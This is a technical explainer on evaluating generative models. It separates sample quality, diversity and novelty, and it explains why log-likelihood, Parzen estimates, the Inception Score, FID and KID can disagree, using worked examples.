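# Evaluating generative models: separating sample quality, diversity and novelty

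## What a generative model can be good at

A generative model learns from examples to produce new items of the same kind. Image and video generators are generative models, as are the language models behind chatbots and systems that propose molecules or make up patient records. Evaluating them means judging the sample quality, diversity and novelty of their output. For an image generator, quality is how convincing each picture looks, diversity is how much of the range of real pictures the output covers, and novelty is whether the pictures are new or copied from the training data. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so they need separate names and, as far as possible, separate measurements.

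*Generative Modeling*, an MIT Press encyclopedia entry by Zhu and Isola (2025), divides the work of a generative model into learning and sampling. During learning, the model's internal numbers change until they describe a probability distribution that could have produced the training examples. Sampling means drawing new items at random from that distribution. A cat picture generator, for example, takes in random numbers along with any instruction. The random numbers determine what the instruction leaves open, such as the cat's pose and the lighting, so two runs produce different cats.

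A generative model's target is the reference distribution, the probabilities with which real items occur, which nobody can write down. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, MIT course notes by Holderrieth and Erives (2025), treats a dataset as a finite number of draws from this distribution, a proxy that improves as the dataset grows. For proteins, the draws might be the hundreds of thousands of experimentally determined structures in a public data bank. Even that many draws cover an enormous space only sparsely. A color image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of about 200,000 numbers, as *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) points out, and only a tiny fraction of such lists look like anything other than static. A user's prompt narrows the target to the items that fit it, but there are usually still a great many of them.

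### Why there is no answer key

A classifier is easy to evaluate because each photograph has one correct label. Its developers keep some labeled photographs out of training, run the finished classifier on them and count how often it outputs "dog" for a dog. These photographs, called held-out data, serve as an answer key. A generator told to make a picture of a dog has no such key because, as Holderrieth and Erives put it, there is no single "best" image of a dog. The generator's picture will not and should not match any of the held-out photographs.

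Scoring a model's output by its squared distance from one held-out photograph per request can reward wrong answers when a request has several correct ones. Suppose each item is a single number, and the two correct answers, 0 and 10, are equally common. A model that always answers 0 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 50. A model that always answers 5 has a squared error of 25 every time, so it scores better even though 5 is never right. *Explorative Modeling* (Gladstone, Ji and Du, 2026) describes the same effect in images: when many targets fit one input, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, a blur that matches no real picture.

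The same difficulty arises beyond pictures. Beigy's lecture slides, *Evaluating Generative Models* (2025), give the example of summarizing a text, which also has no single true answer. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) says that generative models in general lack the "obvious" target that classification has.

Held-out data remain useful, but for a different question: how much probability does the model give to real items that played no part in its training? The usual measure is the log-likelihood, averaged over the held-out items:

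$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(x_i)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the held-out items and $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to item $x_i$. Higher is better. Logarithms to base 2 give a figure in bits, natural logarithms a figure in nats. A model that gives each held-out item a probability of 1/4 scores −2 bits, and one that gives each a probability of 1/1,024 scores −10. (Many image models treat pixel values as continuous. For them $q$ is a probability density, which can exceed 1, so the average can come out positive.)

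*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents the same average, taken over the training examples, as a standard training objective. Testing needs held-out items because a model can raise its average on the training examples simply by memorizing them. Some models can generate items but offer no practical way to compute the probability of a given one, so this average can't be used to evaluate them.

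### What people use them for

Generating items and assigning probabilities to them are separate abilities, and different uses need different ones. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) lists compression, denoising, inpainting (filling in missing parts of an image), texture synthesis, semi-supervised learning and unsupervised feature learning. Compression needs only the probabilities. An efficient code gives probable items short descriptions, and the average length in bits of a lossless code built for the model is the negative log-likelihood, so compression can be evaluated without samples. In denoising and inpainting, the model supplies a clean or complete image that is plausible given the damaged one. Semi-supervised learning uses many unlabeled examples to improve a classifier that has only a few labeled ones, and feature learning produces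 descriptions of the data for other programs to use. Of these uses, only texture synthesis has the model's unconstrained output as its product. Because the uses differ so much, Theis and colleagues concluded that evaluation must match the application.

Many of today's uses depend on the output itself. One is making training data for other models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of artificial web, code and science text that DatologyAI generated to train language models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing. Another use is designing molecules. Gavi's *How generative AI and physics can help design new antibiotics* (2026) reports on scientists who combine AI with physics simulations to design peptides, short chains of amino acids, against drug-resistant bacteria.

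In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), writing was the largest category of work conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, at 28 to 42 percent depending on the country. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) gives a finer breakdown, in which translation accounts for about 9 percent of conversations, fiction for 8.5 percent and editing or critique for 8 percent.

These jobs require different qualities. Somebody who wants a paragraph translated needs one good translation. A batch of candidate antibiotics is of little use if the candidates are all alike or already known. Diversity seems to matter directly for training data. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained on more varied synthetic versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, tended to be more accurate.

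### Fidelity, diversity and novelty

Fidelity, or sample quality, is how convincing or valid individual outputs are. For example, a generated photograph has to look real, while a generated molecule has to obey the rules of chemistry. If there is a prompt, the output must also fit it. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) includes this condition in its notion of sufficient quality. A judge can assess the fidelity of one output without seeing the others.

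Diversity is a property of a set of outputs, and the word refers to two different quantities. Coverage is the share of the reference distribution that the outputs reach, so measuring it requires real data. Internal variety is how much the outputs differ from one another, which can be measured without real data. One can be high while the other is zero. A generator of random noise practically never makes the same image twice, so it has high internal variety, as *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* warns, but it covers none of the distribution of real photographs.

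Coverage is easiest to understand when the reference distribution has modes, which are clusters of similar items. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with cat pictures. Orange tabbies form one mode and calico cats another, while an exotic caracal is an outlier. Gladstone and colleagues instead count every valid dog picture as a mode, but clusters are more practical for evaluation. Mode dropping means that some kinds of real item are missing from the output or too rare in it. Mode collapse means that the output is concentrated on a few kinds. Papers differ in how they use both terms.

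Judging whether items are similar requires a measure of distance, and comparing raw data directly works poorly. Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left changes most of its pixel values, but a viewer wouldn't notice. Evaluators therefore often use a trained neural network to convert every item, real or generated, into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar items lie close together. Which items count as similar then depends on the network.

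Novelty is how far the outputs differ from the training data or, in a stronger sense, from everything already known. A protein that is missing from the training set but recorded in another laboratory's database is new only in the weaker sense. Novelty is in tension with fidelity, because the outputs have to resemble the training examples without repeating them. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* calls generative modeling "somewhat ill-defined" for this reason, and Newson (2025), in *Diffusion Models and Flow Matching*, tells students that simply drawing an item from the database is not enough. Alaa and colleagues call novelty "generalization" and treat it as independent of fidelity and diversity, since a model could score perfectly on both by resampling its training data. A model trained on patient records that did this would release the records of real patients.

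### Four models of one small world

No known metric meets all the requirements that Beigy sets out, which include quality, diversity and generalization beyond the training data. A small invented example helps show why. Suppose a world contains four equally common kinds of item, A, B, C and D, and four models learn from a training set of 1,000 items, 250 of each kind.

**The copyist** reproduces training items. Every output is a real item, so fidelity is perfect, and the four kinds appear equally often because the training set is balanced. Someone who inspected the outputs one by one, or compared the counts of each kind with held-out data, would find nothing wrong. The copyist fails on novelty. Comparing its outputs with the training set would show this directly. A very long run would also reveal the copying, since 10,000 outputs would contain each training item about ten times. Theis and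 colleagues described an image model of this sort, a lookup table of stored training pictures.

**The narrow model** makes only flawless new items of kind A. Its fidelity is as good as the copyist's, but it lacks coverage because it never produces B, C or D, which make up three quarters of the real world. A judge needs real data to establish this, because items of kind A differ enough to give the outputs some variety, and the outputs would be exactly right in a world that contained only A.

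Language models may have a milder form of the same problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used 26,000 requests from real users that had no single correct response, and reported that a model tends to repeat itself and that different models converge on similar ideas. The extent of this is disputed. In one of its main examples, a request for a metaphor involving time, it reported that the responses fell into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined this example and found one dominant comparison followed by a long tail of different ones, which is still much more variety than the narrow model produces. They leave open whether the wider effect is real.

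**The flawed model** makes new items of all four kinds equally often, but half its output is broken, such as an animal with an extra leg or a molecule that could not exist. The other half still covers every kind, and none of the output is copied, so the failure is one of fidelity. Anyone who can recognize a broken item will probably find one within a handful of outputs, without needing the training set or a count of kinds. The broken items can also raise the model's scores for novelty and diversity, because they differ from the training data and often from one another.

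**The ideal model** draws fresh items from the real distribution. It passes on fidelity and coverage, and its output is new relative to the training set, though not necessarily new to the world. A chemist looking for something unlike any known drug might well want a different model. The ideal model is useful to evaluators mainly as a standard of comparison. Held-out items are also fresh draws from the real distribution, so a batch of them fairly represents what the ideal model would produce. This gives evaluators a rough way to check their measures, even though there are no correct answers to check a generator's outputs against. If a measure consistently ranks some model above held-out data, it is measuring something other than closeness to the real distribution.

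## Likelihood and the look of samples vary independently

The copyist, the narrow model and the flawed model each fail in a different way, and it would be convenient to detect all three failures with one measure. Average log-likelihood on held-out data was long the standard candidate. Theis and colleagues showed with a few lines of algebra that, for high-dimensional data such as images, good-looking samples do not imply a high log-likelihood, nor does a high log-likelihood imply good-looking samples. Inspecting samples is therefore not a reliable substitute when a model's log-likelihood is hard to compute.

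### Why log-likelihood was the default

With unlimited held-out data, the average log-likelihood equals a constant set by the data minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the reference distribution. The divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so no model can score higher on average than the reference distribution. The average log-likelihood also determines how well a model can compress data. Theis and colleagues add that in semi-supervised learning, under common simplifying assumptions, the best way to fit a joint model of images and labels to unlabeled images is to maximize the log-likelihood of the images.

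Image data needs some preparation before its log-likelihood is meaningful. Image files usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many models treat the values as continuous. Suppose such a model places a spike of width 0.001 on every whole number. Every real pixel value lands on a spike, where the density is 1,000 times higher than if the model had spread the same probability over a full unit. This raises the log-likelihood by 6.9 nats per value, though the model has learned only that pixel values are whole numbers. Narrower spikes can raise it without limit.

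The remedy is to add a random number between 0 and 1 to every value, so that the data fill the gaps and the spikes stop helping. For an image $x$ with $D$ values, noise $u$ and model density $q$, Jensen's inequality (the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average) gives

$$\int_{[0,1]^D}\log q(x+u)\,du\;\le\;\log\int_{[0,1]^D}q(x+u)\,du\;=\;\log Q(x)$$

Here $Q(x)$ is the total probability the model gives to the unit-sized cell belonging to $x$, so $Q(x)$ is a true probability for the original 8-bit image. The average score on noisy data therefore never exceeds the log-likelihood that determines the compressed size. Researchers usually report the negative of this score in bits per dimension (bits per color value), where lower is better.

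### Great samples, poor likelihood

The copyist provides the first counterexample. Store $N$ training images $x_1,\dots,x_N$, pick one at random for each sample, and add Gaussian noise too faint to see. If the noise has standard deviation $\varepsilon$, the model's density is

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{N}(x;\,x_n,\,\varepsilon^2 I)$$

Every sample looks like a photograph because it is nearly identical to a stored one. But a held-out photograph is very far from all the stored ones relative to $\varepsilon$, so the model assigns it a very low density.

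As an invented example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 256, and a held-out image differs from its nearest stored neighbor by 25 levels at a typical value. The Gaussian formula then subtracts about 25²/2, or 312 nats, per value. A model of pure static, which gives all 256 levels equal probability, loses only ln 256, or 5.5 nats, per value. Held-out log-likelihood therefore detects the copying, because it scores the model far below static even though its samples are photographic.

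### Great likelihood, poor samples

For the opposite case Theis and colleagues borrow an argument from van den Oord and Dambre. Let $p$ now be the density of an excellent model and $q$ the density of a terrible one, such as white noise. A combined model draws each sample from $p$ with probability 1 percent and from $q$ with probability 99 percent, so 99 outputs in 100 are static. Its density is $0.01p(x)+0.99q(x)$. Since $q(x)$ cannot be negative, dropping the second term can only lower the total:

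$$\log[0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)]\;\ge\;\log[0.01\,p(x)]\;=\;\log p(x)-\log 100$$

The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.61, so the combined model loses at most 4.61 nats on any image.

That is very little for an image. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values. Spread over these values, 4.61 nats is 0.0015 nats per value, or about 0.002 bits. Results in bits per dimension usually have two decimal places, so rounding would often hide the change. Different models can differ by thousands of nats per image on CIFAR-10. Even a model that produced one good image in a million would lose only 13.8 nats.

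In compression terms, we can turn a code for the excellent model into a code for the combined model by starting each file with a prefix of log₂ 100, or 6.6, bits that signals "use $p$". Each file grows by only that prefix, no matter how much static the combined model generates when sampled. This loss, equal to 4.61 nats, is small for a large image because the log-likelihood grows roughly in proportion to the number of values while the prefix length stays fixed. It would be enormous for data consisting of a single number.

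The flawed model in the small world of A, B, C and D is a mild case. If its intact half matched the ideal model's output, breaking the other half would lower the log-likelihood by at most log 2, or one bit, per item.

If $q$ is instead the copyist, which replays training images with imperceptible noise, 99 percent of the samples look real. The bound is the same because it holds for any $q$, so mixing in the copyist gives any model realistic samples and lowers its log-likelihood by at most 4.61 nats. Two models with almost the same log-likelihood can therefore produce very different samples, nearly all static from one and nearly all perfect photographs from the other. The photographs would be copies, so novelty falls as fidelity improves.

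### Why the bad sampler is still useful

It might seem that something must be wrong with a measure that rates a static generator so highly. But the combined model would still work well in many applications. Suppose the task is to predict $y$, which could be an image's label or its missing pixels, from the part $x$ that is visible. The combined model's prediction is a weighted average:

$$\alpha\,p(y\mid x)+(1-\alpha)\,q(y\mid x),\qquad \alpha=\sigma\big(\ln p(x)-\ln q(x)-\ln 99\big)$$

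The weight $\alpha$ is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that $x$ came from $p$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before seeing an image, the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of $q$, so the formula includes $-\ln 99$, a penalty of 4.6 nats on $p$. A real photograph reverses those odds. If $p$ averages −1.8 nats per value on CIFAR-10 and the static model $q$ averages −5.5, the difference over a whole image exceeds 11,000 nats, so $\alpha$ is indistinguishable from 1 and practically all of the prediction comes from the excellent model $p$.

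When the combined model generates freely, $q$ dominates because the prior odds favor it. Classification and inpainting start from a real image, which shifts the odds strongly enough that $p$ dominates. A developer who judged this model by its samples would throw away a good classifier.

### How far the argument reaches

Theis and colleagues call log-likelihood and visual appearance "largely independent". The constructions prove that neither criterion implies the other, but they don't show that the two are uncorrelated among models that people train, which aren't designed to produce 99 percent static. A perfect model scores well on both, so the two could well improve together in practice.

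An earlier study had found that the higher a model's likelihood, the harder its image patches were to tell from real ones. In *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics*, Gerhard, Wichmann and Bethge (2013) showed observers two textures, each tiled from 64 tiny grayscale patches. (Bethge is also an author of the 2015 critique.) One texture held real patches cut from photographs, and the other held patches whose content the experimenters had shuffled without changing their probability under a given model. If the model had captured everything people notice, observers would have had to guess, and would have been right half the time. They picked the real texture 96 percent of the time against the model with the lowest likelihood, about 70 percent against two intermediate models, and about 56 percent against the one with the highest likelihood at the same patch sizes.

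Theis and colleagues reply that the patches were small, that all of the models aimed to minimize KL divergence, and that the correlation might disappear with other training objectives or another set of models. The first point is strong. On a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, the mixture trick lowers the log-likelihood by 6.6 bits, or 0.27 bits per pixel, which is almost half of the 0.6-bit gap between the worst and best of these models. The trick would therefore show up clearly in the likelihood at that size. The correlation was also somewhat fragile. Gerhard and colleagues found that the order of the models changed when they equalized variations in contrast, and disappeared when they reduced the patches to black and white.

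In *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) estimated log-likelihoods for models of MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Some were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train against a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. Two GANs of different sizes produced digits that looked equally good, but their log-likelihoods differed by almost 300 nats. A variational autoencoder, which is trained to maximize a lower bound on the likelihood, had a log-likelihood 364 nats higher than the larger GAN's.

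The larger GAN's digit counts were badly skewed, with 37 ones and a single two in a batch of 100, but this could not explain the gap in log-likelihood. Generating a digit ten times too rarely lowers the log-likelihood by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats. Wu and colleagues then searched for the GAN outputs closest to particular real digits and found no good match for some of those digits, which suggests that the GAN had dropped finer modes, such as unusual ways of writing a digit. So log-likelihood can reveal lost coverage that is hard to see in samples, even though a large imbalance between classes barely changes it. The exact figures need some caution because a GAN has no usable density, so the researchers had to add Gaussian noise to its outputs to define one.

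### Diffusion models and flows

In diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, improving likelihood has often made samples look worse, and vice versa. Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, trace this to the noise levels. Steps at high noise determine a picture's overall structure, which viewers notice, while steps at low noise determine fine pixel statistics, which account for much of the likelihood but which viewers mostly don't notice.

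They merged two existing models: EDM, whose design favors image quality, and VDM, whose design favors likelihood. The merged model runs EDM while the noise is high, then switches to VDM. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images. Lower values are better in every column below.

| Model | CIFAR-10, bits per dimension | CIFAR-10, FID | ImageNet32, bits per dimension | ImageNet32, FID |
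|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 3.21 | 2.02 | 4.04 | 7.38 |
| VDM | 2.64 | 9.37 | 3.72 | 9.85 |
| Merged | 2.63 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 6.58 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap of 0.57 bits per dimension between EDM and VDM amounts to about 1,750 bits per image, yet EDM, which has the worse likelihood, makes much better pictures. The merged model matches or beats both of them on both measures, so a developer doesn't have to choose between likelihood and appearance. This fits the 2015 argument well, because if the two can vary separately, it should be possible to improve one without harming the other. Esfandiari and colleagues chose the switching point by trying several, though on CIFAR-10 the next one gave almost equally good results (2.62 bits per dimension and an FID of 2.14).

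A trade-off seems to appear partly because networks have limited capacity. Kim (2026), in *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models*, shows that measuring a diffusion model's training error in a different quantity, such as the noise instead of the clean image, amounts to weighting the noise levels differently. The ideal predictor is the same under all of these weights, but a real network can't reach it, so the weights influence where the network makes its errors. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) compares the errors of four diffusion models at each noise level. Models with a larger error in one middle range of noise tended to have better FID, while at somewhat lower noise a larger error went with worse FID.

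Other recent results concern the training loss, which is related to likelihood but not identical to it. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.20 to 0.37 between diffusion loss and FID for diffusion models built on 13 image compressors. This is weak evidence about likelihood, because each compressor gives its diffusion model different data to fit. *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a training run on plankton images. The loss on held-out images reached a minimum and then began to rise, a sign of overfitting, while FID kept improving. Theis and colleagues had warned that judging models by their samples favors those that overfit.

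Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, blame maximum-likelihood training itself for poor samples. The log-likelihood falls steeply when a model gives a real item almost no probability, so training pushes a model of limited capacity to spread its probability widely, and some of it lands on blurry or implausible images. A toy example in the 2015 critique shows the same spreading. Fine-tuning with a GAN-style objective lowered EDM's FID on CIFAR-10 from 1.79 to 1.30, and lowered the FID of an autoregressive image model, which builds a picture piece by piece, from 1.92 to 1.73. These gains show that the models could produce better samples than they did after likelihood training, but not whether their likelihood got worse, or by how much.

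The best recent evidence that likelihood and sample quality are correlated comes from normalizing flows, networks that convert images to noise and back by reversible steps and can therefore compute exact likelihoods. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced a flow called TarFlow and found that its training loss and FID fell together, both during a training run and across versions of different depth. TarFlow also set a record of 2.99 bits per dimension on 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet photographs, using the narrow uniform noise that likelihood comparisons require, but sampling from models trained with that noise caused constant numerical problems and produced no sensible images. Good pictures required Gaussian noise about twenty times wider, plus a step to clean the samples afterwards.

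These results suggest that likelihood is a fair guide to how samples look when developers scale up one kind of model with a fixed recipe, but an unreliable one when they compare different recipes.

### Likelihood in language models

For text, researchers usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a confident model that makes mistakes can score better than a less confident but more accurate one. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 at 95 positions out of 100, but at the other five ranks a wrong token first and gives the correct one 0.1. Its perplexity is 1.13. Another model ranks the correct token first at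 all 100 positions but gives it a probability of only 0.6 each time, so its perplexity is higher, at 1.67.

Perplexity also doesn't measure how efficiently a model generates text. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares types of diffusion language model, which refine many tokens at once instead of generating them strictly from left to right. Masked diffusion models had the best likelihood as the models grew, but other types could be preferable in practice because they generate text more efficiently.

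A related practice is to score a model's output by its perplexity under a second language model. This measures how predictable the output is, not how well the first model fits held-out text. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) applies it to two diffusion language models, MDLM and DiDi-Instruct. DiDi-Instruct had better (lower) perplexity in all eight comparisons, by factors of 1.5 to 4.7. MDLM won seven of the eight on judged quality and tied the other, and its output was more diverse in all eight. DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible sentences, and repeated text is easy to predict.

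### The likelihood of a single picture

The same problem arises for anyone who picks the best of several generated images by likelihood. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that searches for the images with the highest density under a diffusion model. It returned blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring real photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across these images, likelihood had a 97 percent correlation with low information content, as measured by compressed file size. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) finds the same pattern in autoregressive models, flows and other networks, which tend to give the highest densities to images with smooth backgrounds and little detail.

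The most probable outcome can be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. That sequence is about $e^{162}$ times more probable than any particular sequence with 600 heads, but in practice it never occurs, because sequences with about 600 heads are so numerous that together they have nearly all the probability. Similarly, a model can assign a smooth, empty image a higher likelihood than a typical image and still almost never generate one. These findings concern the ranking of individual images, so they don't make the average log-likelihood of held-out data any less valid as a measure of fit.

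### No loss function for every purpose

Theis and colleagues conclude that no single loss function suits every use of a generative model, and that good performance in one application is poor evidence of good performance in another. A compressor has to give adequate probability to every plausible image, while a program that fills a hole in a photograph may need just one plausible filling. For image synthesis, they accept that people should judge the pictures by eye. Real photographs do very well on that test, as they should on any sensible one, but they score worse than a crude model on Parzen window estimates, once a common substitute for log-likelihood.

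## Scores that compress everything into one number

Several scores, including Parzen window estimates, reduce a generative model's performance to a single number. A model can miss part of the real data or produce implausible items, and each score's formula sets the relative weight of these two failures. Different formulas weight them differently, so they can rank the same models in different orders.

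### Fitting one Gaussian to several clusters

Theis and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy problem. They fitted a single round Gaussian to data drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. No single Gaussian can match such data, so the best fit depends on how one measures the distance between the data distribution $p$ and the model $q$. They compared three measures.

The KL divergence is the average, over real items, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

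$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two, $m=(p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no densities, only items from both sources and a kernel $k$, a function that is large for similar items:

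$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p,q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent real items, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent outputs of the model. MMD is large when items resemble others from the same source more than they resemble items from the other source.

Minimizing the KL divergence produced a broad Gaussian that covered all the data and the empty space between the clusters. Minimizing JSD or MMD produced a Gaussian that fitted one cluster well but did not cover the rest.

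A made-up one-dimensional example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose 70 percent of the data form a cluster around 10 and 30 percent a cluster around −10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The broad candidate is the Gaussian with the data's mean (4) and standard deviation (9.2). The narrow candidate matches the larger cluster exactly. Lower is better in every column, and the MMD column uses the kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$.

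| Candidate | KL (nats) | JSD (nats) | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Narrow | 59.4 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

Items in the smaller cluster lie 20 standard deviations from the center of the narrow candidate, which lowers the log-likelihood of each by about 200 nats. They make up 30 percent of the data, so they add about 60 nats to the KL divergence. JSD cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however badly a model misses part of the data, so missing the smaller cluster adds little to it. The broad candidate scores worse on JSD and MMD because about 70 percent of its output lies more than three standard deviations from both cluster centers, where there are almost no real items.

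If a model can match the data exactly, and there is enough data, minimizing any of the three measures leads to the same result. Real models always fall short somewhere, so the choice of measure matters. Minimizing KL divergence tends to produce something like the flawed model, with full coverage and many bad outputs, while minimizing JSD or MMD may produce something closer to the narrow model. GANs have a theoretical connection to JSD, but Theis and colleagues caution that the objective GANs optimize in practice can be very different.

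### Parzen windows and improper scores

When a model offered no way to compute probabilities, researchers often estimated them from its samples. They placed a small Gaussian, called a Parzen window, on each of $M$ samples $y_1,\dots,y_M$ and then calculated the log-likelihood of held-out data under the resulting density:

$$\hat q(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal N(x;\,y_m,\,h^2I)$$

The researcher chooses the width $h$, and $M$ was commonly 10,000. Theis and colleagues tested the method on a Gaussian fitted to 6-by-6-pixel patches, for which they could compute the true log-likelihood. Even for images that small, the estimate would have needed an infeasible number of samples to come close to the true value.

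This estimate was inaccurate, and it also ranked models incorrectly. On MNIST, a GAN scored 225 nats, and images from the training set, which are draws from the true distribution, scored 243. A model that Theis and colleagues built with k-means, a simple method for sorting data into groups, scored 313. They used k-means to find 10,000 group averages, or centroids, in the training images, and the model's samples were centroids picked at random. The model's actual log-likelihood is minus infinity, because it can produce only those 10,000 images and gives every other image a probability of zero.

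The centroids probably score higher because averages lie closer to new data than individual images do. If each pixel value in a group of images has variance $s^2$ around the group's average, the squared distance per pixel value from a held-out image is about $s^2$ to the average and about $2s^2$ to another randomly chosen image in the group. A Parzen estimate depends on these distances, so it gives blurry averages a higher score than real digits.

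Decision theorists call a score improper if a false distribution can get a better expected score than the true one. Suppose the chance of rain is 70 percent, and a forecast's score is the probability it gave to what happened. An honest forecast scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, on average. A forecast of certain rain averages 0.7, so the rule rewards exaggeration. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, the honest forecast has the best average, and a forecast of certain rain scores minus infinity on the first dry day. Log-likelihood is therefore strictly proper, which means that only the true distribution achieves the best expected score.

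### The Inception Score

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed an automatic substitute for human judges, with which they found it correlated well. Their Inception Score uses Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet:

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

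For each generated image $x$, Inception outputs a probability $p(y\mid x)$ for every category $y$, and $p(y)$ is the average of these over all the generated images. The score rises when the images show recognizable objects, which Inception classifies confidently, and when they are varied enough to spread those classifications over many categories. It can range from 1 to 1,000, and higher is better. Salimans and colleagues advised using about 50,000 images, because the score partly measures variety.

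The formula measures variety between categories but not within them. A model that makes only dogs of one breed would score close to 1, even if every picture were perfect. But the score would be close to 1,000 for a model that kept repeating one clear picture from each category.

The Inception Score also uses no real images, so it can't measure whether the output resembles the data. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) trained eight GANs on photographs of bedrooms, which don't vary much across ImageNet's categories. Real bedrooms scored 2.36, lower than the output of all eight GANs, and the highest score, 3.46, went to one of the three GANs with the worst FID. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 232 for real ImageNet photographs that no model had trained on. Every generator in its main comparison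 scored higher, some above 300. The Inception Score is therefore improper in practice even on ImageNet, the dataset that best suits it.

### FID and KID

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to bring real images into the comparison. The evaluator runs both sets of images through Inception but takes 2,048 numbers from a layer near the end of the network instead of the category probabilities. These numbers are the image's embedding. The evaluator then calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the embeddings in each set, with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated:

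$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

This is the squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes FID as a convenient Gaussian stand-in for the Wasserstein distance between the embeddings themselves, which is much harder to calculate.

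Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces in several ways, including blur, noise and black rectangles, and found that FID rose steadily with the amount of damage. According to *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, implementation details such as the resizing method or JPEG compression can also change FID, and in extreme cases degrading the images improves the score.

With a single feature, the FID formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real data follow a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 produces too little variety. One with the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.5 produces too many extreme items, and one with the right standard deviation but a mean of 0.5 is off-center. All three have an FID of 0.25, so the score alone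 doesn't show which problem a model has.

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) as an alternative. KID is the squared MMD between the same Inception embeddings, with a cubic kernel:

$$k(x,y)=\Big(\frac{x^\top y}{d}+1\Big)^3$$

Here $d$ is the length of the embedding. KID doesn't assume that the embeddings are Gaussian, which they aren't: they are never negative, and about 2 percent of their components are exactly zero. It also compares skewness, which FID ignores. With one feature, multiplying out the kernel gives

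$$\mathrm{KID}=3(\Delta m_1)^2+3(\Delta m_2)^2+(\Delta m_3)^2$$

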